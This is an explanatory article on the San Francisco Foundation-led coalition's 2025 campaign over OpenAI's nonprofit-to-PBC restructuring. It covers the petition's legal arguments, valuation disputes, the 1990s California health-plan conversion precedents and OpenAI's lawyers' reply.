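# Fred Blackwell and the campaign to protect OpenAI's charitable assets

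## Who Fred Blackwell is and what was at stake at OpenAI

Fred Blackwell is the chief executive of the San Francisco Foundation, a Bay Area grantmaking charity. In 2025 he and a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups argued that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was endangering wealth that the law reserves for the public. OpenAI had started as a charity and now wanted to run its business as an ordinary commercial company. Blackwell thought it could do so once the state had ensured that the charity's assets were fully counted and controlled by an independent body. "We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit," he said in April 2025 in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises to Serve Public Good*.

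### The foundation and its coalition

Blackwell, an Oakland native, directed the San Francisco Mayor's Office of Community Development, ran the city's Redevelopment Agency and served as Oakland's interim city administrator before he joined the San Francisco Foundation in 2014, according to the foundation's online biography, *Fred Blackwell*. He had also been a fellow there in the 1990s. He lists being the foundation's spokesperson among his main duties, and he largely played that role in the OpenAI dispute. The detailed legal argument is in documents he signed with dozens of other people.

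A community foundation is a local charity that pools money from many donors and grants it to nonprofits in its area. The San Francisco Foundation is one of the largest in the United States, with $1.6 billion in assets in its 75th year, according to KQED's *San Francisco Foundation Celebrates 75 Years*. It also campaigns on policy, including hotel workers' wages and mixed-income housing, so a public argument with a large company was consistent with its other work. It was already involved in AI, too. In May 2024 it joined two other funders in a commitment to groups working on equity in AI, announced in Kapor Foundation, Omidyar Network and San Francisco Foundation's *National Funders Commit $25M to Center and Accelerate Responsible, Equitable and Ethical AI* (2024).

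The San Francisco Foundation has a stake in charity law because its own work depends on donors believing that money given to charity stays with charity. The coalition's first letter to California's attorney general, San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), lists the credibility of the nonprofit sector among the signatories' reasons for writing. They feared that other founders would copy OpenAI by taking donations and tax exemption while money was scarce, then switching to a for-profit form once profits looked likely. Some signatories had a closer connection to the issue. The California Endowment and The California Wellness Foundation exist because regulators in the 1990s made nonprofit health companies that were becoming businesses transfer their value to new foundations.

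In November 2026, Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, committed $50 million to a donor advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation (San Francisco Foundation, 2026). The donor recommends grants from such a fund. The commitment came more than a year after the events of 2025 and can hardly explain them, but it is relevant to how readers interpret what the foundation says about OpenAI from now on.

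LatinoProsperity, a national nonprofit that works on the Latino wealth gap, led the coalition with the San Francisco Foundation. LatinoProsperity's chief executive, Orson Aguilar, signed the January 29, 2025 letter with Blackwell and 25 others. (The first page is misdated 2024.) In the accompanying press release, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI's Charitable Assets* (2025), Blackwell emphasized the communities he thought most exposed to harm from AI, while Aguilar spoke mainly about precedent.

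The coalition followed on April 9 with a 29-page filing, San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025). This more formal step would oblige the attorney general to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). Bloomberg Law put the membership at about 60, and the coalition's own announcement, Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025), put it at more than 50. Four of the January signatories are missing from the April list, including the Latino Community Foundation, on whose board Blackwell sits. By the end of October the group had taken the name EyesOnOpenAI and had more than 60 member organizations, KPBS (2025) reported.

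The coalition's foundations included the James Irvine Foundation, the Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund and the California Community Foundation. Its labor groups included the California Teamsters Public Affairs Council, the regional council of the food workers' union UFCW, and United Domestic Workers. Its civil-rights groups included Color of Change, the Asian Law Caucus and the Ella Baker Center for Human Rights. Only a few members, such as TechEquity and Oakland Privacy, work mainly on technology. That probably helps explain why the coalition argued mainly about property and control, although the petition also criticizes OpenAI's safety record.

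### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2024

OpenAI, Inc. was incorporated in Delaware as a nonprofit on December 8, 2015. Its certificate of incorporation, which it filed when registering with California's charity registry (OpenAI, 2017), defines its purpose as funding research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public, and releasing that technology as open source "when applicable." The certificate declares the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to this purpose and bars any of its income or assets from benefiting a director, an officer or any other private person.

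Most of the later dispute goes back to that clause, because California courts treat the property of such a corporation as subject to a charitable trust. The trust covers any growth in the property's value as well as the original gift. Suppose people give $1 million to a charity whose founding papers commit it to sheltering stray dogs. The charity buys land with the money, and in ten years the land is worth $20 million. The directors may sell the land, even to a buyer who won't use it to shelter dogs, but they must get a fair price and use all $20 million for sheltering dogs. They may not share out the gain, sell to a friend at a discount, or spend the money on another cause.

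This matters for OpenAI because the gifts were small compared with what came of them. According to OpenAI (2024), the charity raised about $137 million in cash, along with computing credits and discounts. The petition argues that the trust also covers what the charity built with that support, including its software, its research and the organization that produced them. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), written by its lawyers, rejects the petition's account of the company and accuses the coalition of "serious misconceptions."

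By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need something like $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donations would fall far short of that, so they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and limited what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times the money they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Most of the staff moved to the new capped-profit company, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that year.

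The nonprofit now held control of the company and a claim on any profit above the caps. The value of that claim depended on how large one expected OpenAI to become. The petition calls the 100-fold cap preposterously high, and an ordinary startup would almost never reach it. But OpenAI said in 2019 that if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and employees. Later deals made the nonprofit's share even harder to work out. Relying on press and investor commentary, the petition says Microsoft is entitled to 75 percent of profits until it recovers $13 billion and 49 percent after that, with 2 percent going to the nonprofit until Microsoft reaches a cap of about $92 billion. The petition acknowledges that the terms are not entirely public, so these figures are approximate at best.

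In 2020 the nonprofit also rewrote its statement of purpose, committing itself to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and dropping the reference to open source.

The board's control was tested in November 2023, when the directors fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* recounts that most of the employees threatened to quit unless he came back. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Altman soon returned, the directors who had opposed him resigned, and in March 2024 he regained a seat on the board. The petition treats this as proof that the nonprofit could no longer protect its assets or its mission. It is strong evidence that the board could not enforce its most important decision.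 It seems weaker evidence that outside investors had taken over, since the staff's threat to leave also mattered a great deal, though many of the staff held a financial stake too.

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff to pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI again said that it needed capital, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity. Investors had also set a deadline. The petition cites a *New York Times* report that the $6.6 billion they had invested that October would convert into debt if OpenAI did not become a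 for-profit business within two years. That round valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and by the time of the petition the figure was $300 billion. Both figures are for the whole enterprise, and nobody outside OpenAI could calculate the value of the nonprofit's part.

A PBC is still a for-profit company. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. When deciding whether to delay a product for safety reasons, they may therefore weigh the lost revenue against the risk. A charity's directors may consider money too, but only as a means to the charity's purpose. According to the coalition's January letter, only shareholders can sue over a PBC's failure to strike this balance, so Delaware's attorney general cannot. The December plan would have moved the business from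 a board with a single duty, answerable to a public official, to a board with several duties, answerable to investors. OpenAI gave up that part of the plan in May 2025, when it said the nonprofit would stay in control.

### Why two attorneys general had a say

A charity has no shareholders who can sue when its directors misuse its property, and the people it exists to help are often too many or too scattered to act. State law makes the attorney general responsible for acting on their behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries Delaware's attorney general represents in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity."

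Delaware had a say in OpenAI's planned restructuring because OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news of the plan broke, and later hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal.

California's claim to authority rests on the charity's presence in the state. Under American corporate law, the state of incorporation generally governs a corporation's internal affairs, such as its bylaws and board meetings. The petition accepts Delaware's role under this rule but cites an exception that a California appeals court recognized in 2012, for cases in which another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. OpenAI, Inc. has always had its headquarters in California and built up its assets there. California's charity statute also expressly covers out-of-state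 charities that do business or hold property in California. The state's authority does not seem to have been seriously disputed in the end, since the October 2025 settlement, a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025), recites it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could demand documents and testimony under oath, and could ask a court to stop a transaction. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion investment round led by the Japanese company SoftBank. A lawsuit could therefore have cost OpenAI money by delaying the restructuring, even if California eventually lost.

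Bonta's office had already questioned OpenAI about its restructuring before Blackwell's coalition wrote to it. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had been sending letters to both attorneys general since the Altman affair. The Markup reported that Deputy Attorney General Christopher Lamerdin wrote to OpenAI on December 6, 2024, asking it to provide, by January 8, its restructuring plan, the value of its assets and an account of how it meant to transfer them out of the nonprofit. Lamerdin cited the "irrevocably dedicated" clause and the office's responsibility for assets in charitable trust, so the coalition did not need to persuade the office on that point of law. The coalition's letter, sent seven weeks after Lamerdin's, asked Bonta to go to court to block the restructuring until the charitable assets were safe.

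## Blackwell's case for full valuation and independent control

Blackwell described this request as narrower than it sounds. In KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, he said that he did not oppose conversions and that the coalition was not "wagging our fingers around the good or bad of AI." He wanted a proper account of the assets and an independent entity to hold them afterwards. The San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up* includes a similar remark he made to Politico, "This isn't about trying to stop the conversion of nonprofit to for-profit."

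The coalition's documents are harsher. The January letter, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), calls OpenAI's plan "on its face, a violation" of charitable trust principles, because a company that balances public benefit against shareholder value cannot hold assets dedicated to charity alone. Taken literally, this argument would rule out any plan in which a PBC ran the business. But the letter's request is milder, and would let OpenAI restructure once the charitable assets had an independent valuation and governance free of the profit motive. Blackwell's public statements are closer to that request than to the argument.

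Blackwell had asked for independence all along, but by May the lack of it was his main complaint. In January he said the conversion would undermine what the assets were meant to support. In April he allowed that the nonprofit form might no longer suit OpenAI, but said it still owed the public what it had built as a charity. On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Blackwell told the Los Angeles Times he was glad OpenAI was responding, but said it had not dealt with "the independence from profit-seeking of the OpenAI nonprofit." In a statement to the Associated Press the same day, he called on OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent public trust "completely separate from any for-profit interests." He thought nonprofit control was not enough if the nonprofit was run by people tied to the business.

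The coalition addressed both its January letter and its April petition to Bonta, while other groups also wrote to Delaware's attorney general. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, opposed any transfer of control over AGI from a charity to a for-profit enterprise. The coalition, by contrast, concentrated on getting fair market value for whatever the nonprofit gave up, Fortune reported. No price would satisfy someone who thinks a charity should control the development of AGI. Public Citizen's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise* was closer to Blackwell's position.

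### The petition's argument

The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) sets out the legal reasoning, starting from the claim that everything the nonprofit had by 2019 was in charitable trust. It lists almost $50 million in donations and grants from 2018 alone, along with the nonprofit's research: OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for testing systems that learn by trial and error; OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2; and GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It also counts the staff among these assets. They are a harder case than software and research, which a charity can clearly own, because employees can resign. Still, a buyer would certainly pay more for a company with a strong research team.

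The petitioners accept that the nonprofit could lawfully move its staff, research and computing resources into the capped-profit company in 2019, but only because its board controlled the new company. They rely on two federal tax cases about health charities that had gone into business with for-profit partners, in which control was a major issue. This is the most important step in the petition, because if the transfer was legal only through the board's control, and that control later proved to be nominal, the charity had lost its most valuable property without justification. The petitioners also ask Bonta to find out whether the nonprofit negotiated its later deals at arm's length. They could not show that the nonprofit had received too little, because the terms were not fully public.

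The petitioners cite the board's failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023 as evidence that control was nominal. They also say that Altman had kept the directors uninformed. According to the petition, he had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund with $175 million in commitments by May 2023. (He gave up control of it in March 2024.) The petitioners also say that the directors learned of the full release of GPT-2 from Twitter. This looks like a mistake, since the headline of the article they cite is about the launch of ChatGPT, which came three years later. The mistake does not affect the larger point, but this part of the petition rests on press reports. The petitioners wanted Bonta to establish the facts for himself.

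The petitioners also object to the 2020 change in the nonprofit's statement of purpose, which removed the reference to open source. They concede that there are meaningful arguments against releasing powerful AI openly, but argue that assets collected under the original purpose had to stay with it. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California appeals court refused to let a corporation that had run a hospital spend its assets on medical clinics, however useful the clinics might be. The petitioners also infer a profit motive because the change came soon after the partnership with Microsoft began. This seems to be one of the weaker parts of their case, because the original clause committed OpenAI to open source only "when applicable," so the board always had some discretion, and timing alone is thin evidence of motive.

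The December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. As the petitioners read Delaware's statute, a PBC's directors may serve the public but owe it no duty. Owning stock in the company does not give them a conflict of interest, and failing to strike the required balance does not count as disloyalty. In May, OpenAI addressed much of this by announcing that the nonprofit would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them. But that did not resolve the complaint about November 2023, when the board used a similar power to fire Altman and he was soon reinstated.

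The petition's last argument comes from federal tax law. A tax-exempt charity must work mainly for its exempt purpose, and its earnings must not go to private parties. Courts look past formal structure when they apply this test. In 1979, for example, the US Tax Court concluded that a nonprofit called est of Hawaii served to subsidize the for-profit corporations associated with it. The petitioners think OpenAI, Inc. had become something similar, and point to how much less of the profits it would get than Microsoft.

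The petitioners' footnotes cite articles on Motley Fool and Yahoo Finance, a Substack newsletter and a venture capital firm's blog for the profit shares and the cap on Microsoft's return. They cite a Reddit post for the size of Microsoft's investments. None of these is a contract or an official filing. Investors who put in billions of dollars can expect a return, and even accurate figures would not have settled whether they were getting more than a fair one. The petitioners also say that OpenAI did not expect any profit until 2029, so the private gain so far consisted mostly of rising share values. The Internal Revenue Service decides who keeps a federal tax exemption, and the petitioners offered the federal cases to Bonta only as a "road map" for applying California law.

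### The remedies and the numbers

The petitioners asked Bonta to investigate, using forensic accounting to trace the assets, and then to file a lawsuit that would:

- halt the restructuring until OpenAI had resolved the concerns about assets, control and purpose;
- produce a full accounting of everything the charity had received, spent, invested and developed;
- set a full market value on the charitable assets, one that included the right to control OpenAI and came to at least $97.4 billion;
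- transfer all the charitable assets to new or existing charities with strong boards, a relevant track record and no control by OpenAI's management, investors or for-profit companies.

Control of a company has a value of its own because buyers pay extra to choose its directors and decide what it does. If the nonprofit gave up control in exchange for shares worth only as much as its claim on profits, it would receive nothing for that control.

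The $97.4 billion figure comes from a February 2025 offer for the nonprofit's assets by a group of investors led by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor. Altman rejected the offer immediately, but the petitioners treated it as a minimum, reasoning that an asset is worth at least what someone will pay for it. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) calls the bid a sham, and irrelevant in any case because control of the company would not change. The lawyers cite a report that Musk would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan, which suggests that the bid was partly a tactic, though it could still have been a real offer. The point about control is harder to answer, because Musk was bidding for the power to run OpenAI, and after May 5 the nonprofit no longer proposed to give that up.

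Blackwell used a much larger number in the San Francisco Foundation's press release for the petition, *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. He urged Bonta to stop OpenAI from enriching investors with "over $300 billion in nonprofit assets," though elsewhere the release gives the figure as "up to $300 billion." But $300 billion was the value of the whole company in the funding round led by SoftBank. Such a valuation applies the price new investors pay for their stake to everyone's, so it includes the stakes of Microsoft, SoftBank, other investors and employees as well as the nonprofit's. It also seems to include the $40 billion the round was supposed to raise, since one report the petitioners cite gives a valuation of $260 billion.

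If the nonprofit's claim was a third of the company, it was worth $100 billion, close to what Musk offered. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, suggested in introducing an interview with the legal expert Rose Chan Loui that the restructured charity might have over $40 billion or $80 billion in paper assets. The coalition's January press release made the same mistake as Blackwell's April statement, using the earlier company-wide valuation of $157 billion. The petition is more precise. It values OpenAI at $300 billion and requests a minimum of less than a third of that.

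Measured against the coalition's own minimum, Blackwell's statement overstated the amount at stake about threefold. The petitioners agree that the 2019 structure was "technically acceptable," and under that structure investors had paid for a share of the profits. This weakens the possible defense that the larger figure is right because the whole company grew out of charitable research.

The coalition's documents also leave some doubt about what an independent charity would have received. In its petition, the coalition asks for the transfer of "all charitable assets," which seems to include the right to control OpenAI. But in its press release, it asks for the transfer of their assessed value, which suggests that OpenAI would keep the assets and pay for them.

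### The health conversions of the 1990s

California had already made nonprofits pay the public when they became for-profit companies. In 1991 the managers of Health Net, the state's second-largest health maintenance organization (HMO), planned to make it for-profit and buy it. State law required a converting HMO to give its fair market value to a charitable foundation, and the Department of Corporations had to approve the conversion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*.

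The managers put that value at $108 million. They would contribute $1.5 million, and Health Net would pay the rest over 15 years out of its own business. In the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net's Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*, Health Net's chairman said the accounting firm Ernst & Young had arrived at the figure independently, under the department's guidelines. But an insurer offered $135 million, an investor group offered $200 million, and by November there were bids of up to $300 million, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Health Net, which by then claimed to be worth $127 million, ignored them. Critics accused it of self-dealing because members of the buyout team dominated its board.

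The conversion created The California Wellness Foundation in 1992. The San Francisco Foundation says the new foundation received $300 million in cash and 80 percent of the for-profit company's stock. Grantmakers In Health, an association of health funders, puts the initial value at about $350 million, which grew to more than $1 billion after later mergers. The California Wellness Foundation's *Our Story* partly credits activists who fought for a fair valuation. Health Net is probably the best argument for treating Musk's bid as a minimum, because an accounting firm that followed official guidelines had valued it at barely a third of what outsiders were offering.

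Blue Cross of California took longer. In January 1993 it moved most of its managed care business into WellPoint, a for-profit subsidiary. Regulators approved the move without requiring a formal payment to charity, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). The Department of Corporations later concluded that the deal had failed to protect the charity's assets, and its commissioner, Gary Mendoza, pressed Blue Cross for more. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that in May 1994 Blue Cross offered a foundation 22.5 percent of its stake in WellPoint and promised $100 million to health charities that year.

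By September the offer had grown to a foundation worth more than $2 billion. Mendoza asked for public comment that December. The Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Foundation Proposal Wins Support* (1994) describes patients and a hospital president urging quick approval, while critics wanted safeguards to keep the foundation from funneling money to WellPoint. Mendoza did not rush the decision, and by early 1996 regulators had required Blue Cross to dedicate its entire 80 percent stake in WellPoint to charity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996).

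Blue Cross eventually gave up more than $3.2 billion in cash and stock, which created The California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The department hired its own consultants to advise on the valuation and on how to govern the foundations. Governing's *Stinging the Blues* attributes the outcome partly to politics, since WellPoint had annoyed the governor and insulted a leading legislator, and says the fight took up nearly all of Mendoza's three years in office. WellPoint survived, and its share price later tripled.

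The California HealthCare Foundation is the only one of the three foundations that did not sign the petition against OpenAI. The January letter says states made the health companies fund foundations before they could convert. That is wrong about Blue Cross, because the state had already let the business move and had to reopen the matter. If anything, that history makes the precedent more useful to the coalition, because it shows an approval need not be final.

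### Whether the precedent fits OpenAI

OpenAI's lawyers rejected the comparison, arguing that the health cases relied on a statute that does not apply to OpenAI. They cited section 5914 of California's Corporations Code, which covers nonprofits that operate or control a health facility. They seem to have cited the wrong law because, according to the coalition's January letter, the legislature adopted those provisions in 1996, four years after the Health Net conversion and well after Mendoza had begun pressing Blue Cross.

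But an earlier law required converting HMOs to give their fair market value to charity. The Department of Corporations administered it, and was still in charge of managed care when the California Legislature's *AB 78* (1999) proposed a new department for that job. OpenAI's broader point therefore stands. Mendoza had a law written for health plans and the power to withhold approval, whereas Bonta had no such law for a technology charity and would have had to prove a breach of general charity law in court. The petition blurs this difference by crediting "actions by the Attorney General in the 1990s," although the January letter does mention the Department of Corporations. In 2025, a state bill that would have blocked OpenAI's conversion was rewritten to deal with aircraft liens, KQED reported. Its sponsor's office said the original subject was complex and needed more time.

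General charity law has sometimes been enough. Governing describes a common-law doctrine, *cy pres*, that requires a charity that changes its function to use its assets for a purpose as close as possible to the original one. Missouri let its St. Louis Blue Cross plan move about 80 percent of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, and later tried to recover the charitable assets. The insurer sued the state, lost, and settled by funding a health foundation with stock later worth about $400 million. Nevada's regulators, by contrast, failed to value their plan before its assets left the state, and obtained $1.5 million. The outcomes seem to have depended heavily on how hard officials pushed.

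OpenAI also argued that nothing was being converted, because the nonprofit would continue to exist and would control the PBC. This distinguishes it from Blue Cross of California less than it appears to, since Blue Cross was also a nonprofit parent with its main business in a for-profit subsidiary when Mendoza began making demands. Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, however, the Blue Cross parent later planned to become a for-profit itself.

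The charities' purposes differ more. A health insurer's charitable mission is to help people get care, and a foundation can continue that work by making grants. OpenAI's charitable purpose depends much more on decisions made inside the company that builds AGI, and grants would be a poor substitute for a vote on those decisions. Under the *Queen of Angels* rule, an independent charity would also have to spend the money on OpenAI's original purpose, so it could not simply pay for housing or clinics in California. The petitioners accept this and ask for recipients able to advance the same charitable purposes.

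An independent charity could have kept some influence over OpenAI by holding voting shares in it. The health foundations initially held stock in the companies they came from, and were independent because they had separate boards. Blackwell's call in May for a trust "completely separate from any for-profit interests" seems to rule out holding such shares.

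## OpenAI's answer and the points in dispute

OpenAI wanted the nonprofit and the company to stay connected, not separate cleanly. Under the plan it announced on May 5, 2025, the capped-profit company would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would control it and own a large block of its shares. OpenAI's lawyers gave Bonta the details on May 15, in their reply to the petition. The nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent for some major decisions, including any change to its mission and any sale of the company.

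Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said she would check that the nonprofit kept "appropriate control," according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). SoftBank's finance chief told investors that from its perspective "nothing has really changed," according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* in the newsletter Obsolete. Critics took this as a sign that the promised control would be weak. But the remark could simply reflect that SoftBank had already invested in a company controlled by a nonprofit.

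### The lawyers' case

The lawyers argued first that OpenAI could not have pursued its mission on donations. GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. They put the cost of developing GPT-3 in the billions of dollars. That is hard to reconcile with the $1 billion Microsoft had invested in 2019, but even a small fraction of the cost they gave would have strained a charity that relied on donations. For 2025, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI, and Google planned to spend $75 billion. The lawyers wrote that if OpenAI fell behind, AGI would belong to companies with no charitable mission.

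This is probably the best argument in the letter. A charity set up to make AGI benefit humanity achieves little if someone else builds it. But the argument only shows that OpenAI needed investors, not how much of the company the charity should keep.

The lawyers added that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer ordinary shares. Obsolete points out that Bloomberg had reported that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. Both may be true, since some investors can decline while others seek more than they can get, but the excess demand makes the need for a new structure look less urgent.

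The lawyers said the nonprofit had received a fair price for the assets it transferred in 2019. It got a capped stake in the new company, which an independent valuation had put at fair market value, and kept the right to all profits above the caps. The lawyers argued that these two interests had replaced the software and research team as the charity's main assets, and that nobody had diverted anything because the charity still held both. They also said the California cases the petitioners had cited were different because they involved fraudulent telemarketing and charities accused of giving assets to their own members. The lawyers' defense of the transfer depends on the 2019 valuation, but they gave neither the figure nor the name of the firm that produced it.

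They also denied that private gain for staff and investors made the charity improper. They argued that OpenAI needed to offer employees a financial stake to recruit them, and that other charities own businesses that deal with commercial partners. They cited the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the for-profit company behind the Firefox browser. The comparison is imperfect because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of that company. Google and Yahoo paid the company for search deals but did not get a share of its profits. The lawyers had an easier answer on federal tax exemption, because Bonta's office had written that this was a matter for the Internal Revenue Service when it refused in April to let Musk sue on the state's behalf.

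Finally, the lawyers said the petitioners' remedies no longer applied because the nonprofit was keeping control. They argued that there was therefore no sale to stop, no need to put a price on control and no reason to give the assets to anyone else. They also faulted the petitioners for claiming that OpenAI planned to end nonprofit control. As Obsolete notes, this criticism was unfair because that was OpenAI's announced plan when the petitioners wrote.

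A larger problem with the argument against a valuation is that, according to the same letter, the nonprofit will exchange its economic interests in the capped-profit company for shares in the PBC, and an exchange needs a price whoever is in control. This price was especially hard to set because the new shares would have no caps. Suppose the caps entitled investors and employees to the first $200 billion in total, ignoring the nonprofit's own capped stake. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $800 billion under the old structure, but only $250 billion if it owned a quarter of the PBC. If OpenAI paid out $200 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old structure and $50 billion under the new one. A fair exchange therefore depended on how likely one thought enormous profits were, and OpenAI had told investors in 2019 that it expected such profits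 if it succeeded.

### Whether control amounts to independence

In May, Blackwell had complained about who ran the nonprofit, so a promise that it would stay in charge did not answer him. The lawyers replied that most of the nonprofit's directors were independent. They listed, among others, Larry Summers, the former Treasury Secretary; Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who used to run the Gates Foundation; and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who works on AI safety. These people had careers outside OpenAI, but the coalition wanted a stricter standard that required the board to have no ties to the for-profit company, which would exclude anyone who sat on both boards.

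The lawyers did not promise that the foundation and the PBC would have separate boards, and after the restructuring the two boards shared all but one member, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The power to remove PBC directors is a much weaker check when the people who hold it would mostly be removing themselves. Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, told the Chronicle that the two organizations were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles."

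Blackwell wanted a charity that could spend its money without worrying about the company's interests. Having the same directors on both boards helps the charity steer the company, because directors who oversee the business know what it is about to release, while a separate board might find out too late to object. It is hard to design a single board that does both jobs well.

### Keeping the technology under a charity

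The Not For Private Gain group cared mainly about who would control OpenAI. Ten former OpenAI employees signed its April letter, with support from three Nobel laureates, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*. One of the ten, Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser, told the Associated Press he was worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created."

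In its reply to the May 5 plan, Not For Private Gain (2025) called the change a possible step in the right direction but argued that the nonprofit would have much less control than before. The capped-profit company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any duty to make a profit, and the nonprofit ran the company through a management entity it wholly owned. In a PBC, the nonprofit would be a shareholder. Shareholders elect directors, but the directors run the company, and the law would require them to balance the mission against profit. The nonprofit could fire directors who put profit first, but their replacements would have the same legal duty and might make the same choice.

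The attorneys general would lose power too, since anything that moved out of the nonprofit's reach would also move out of theirs.

The group compared six existing safeguards with what it expected under the new plan. "By default" means Delaware law would not supply the safeguard, so it would exist only if OpenAI added it.

| Safeguard | Existing structure | May 5 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No, by default |
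| Leaders have a duty to that purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No, by default |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Yes | No |
| A majority of the board is independent | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit once OpenAI develops it | Yes | No, by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project close to AGI | Yes | Unknown |

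Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require a clause in the PBC's founding certificate that put the mission first. It also wanted the nonprofit to be able to fire the PBC's executives and directors, or some other enforcement system at least as strong as state oversight. The lawyers' letter confirmed the power over directors, which had been in doubt, but did not mention executives. Tyler Whitmer, one of the group's lawyers, told Obsolete that this was "a far cry" from the control the nonprofit already had.

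The coalition's main remedy fits awkwardly with this position. If the nonprofit's assets went to outside charities, its right to control OpenAI would have to be either transferred or bought out. A new charity could take over that right, but would then need the expertise to supervise a leading AI developer. If OpenAI bought it out instead, the charity would have more money, but nobody with a charitable duty would be in charge of AGI, which is the outcome Not For Private Gain was trying to prevent.

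The petitioners tried to put a price on control. If the nonprofit's claim on profits was worth $60 billion, Musk's $97.4 billion bid would imply another $37.4 billion for control. But a bid shows what control is worth to the bidder, and an auction would not reveal what it is worth to the public. The power to delay a dangerous product might be worth very little to an investor but a great deal to the public.

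The two groups' arguments support each other on one point. If Not For Private Gain was right that the nonprofit would go from managing the company to voting its shares, then the nonprofit was giving up some control after all, and the coalition could reasonably ask what the nonprofit was getting in return.

### The 2019 filing and the 2023 board crisis

The petitioners say section 5913 of California's Corporations Code required OpenAI to report the 2019 transfer to the state's attorney general. OpenAI's lawyers say it did report the new structure, and cite an annual registration renewal form from November 30, 2020, more than 20 months after OpenAI announced the change.

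Section 5913 requires notice 20 days before a nonprofit disposes of all or substantially all of its assets, so a form filed the following year would not satisfy it. But the section is part of the law for nonprofits incorporated in California, and the petitioners do not explain why it would bind a Delaware corporation. They may be wrong about the duty even if they are right that OpenAI gave no advance notice. Late reporting would mean that the state had no chance to examine the price beforehand, though it would not show that the price was unfair.

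The two sides also disagree about why nearly all of OpenAI's staff backed Altman in November 2023. The petitioners stress that employees and investors had "enormous financial stakes" in the company's profits. OpenAI's lawyers said the staff were dedicated to the mission and called it an "outrageous claim" that they had acted solely for money, though the petitioners had not said "solely."

A former employee who signed the letter supporting Altman told Obsolete that the lawyers' account was a lie. OpenAI was in the middle of a tender offer, a chance for staff to sell their shares, and people had millions of dollars at stake. But the former employee also said many colleagues signed because they thought the company would otherwise die, even though they didn't really trust Altman. This is one anonymous account, and it suggests mixed motives more than simple greed. The motives also matter less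 than either side implies, because the board had to back down either way.

The board may no longer have been weak by 2025. The lawyers pointed out that it had added five independent directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. The former employee, however, thought most of the new directors were loyal to Altman. The reforms are real, but the board had not had another public confrontation with Altman to test them. The lawyers also denied that Microsoft had ever controlled OpenAI, since it had no vote on the board and had given up its observer's seat in July 2024.

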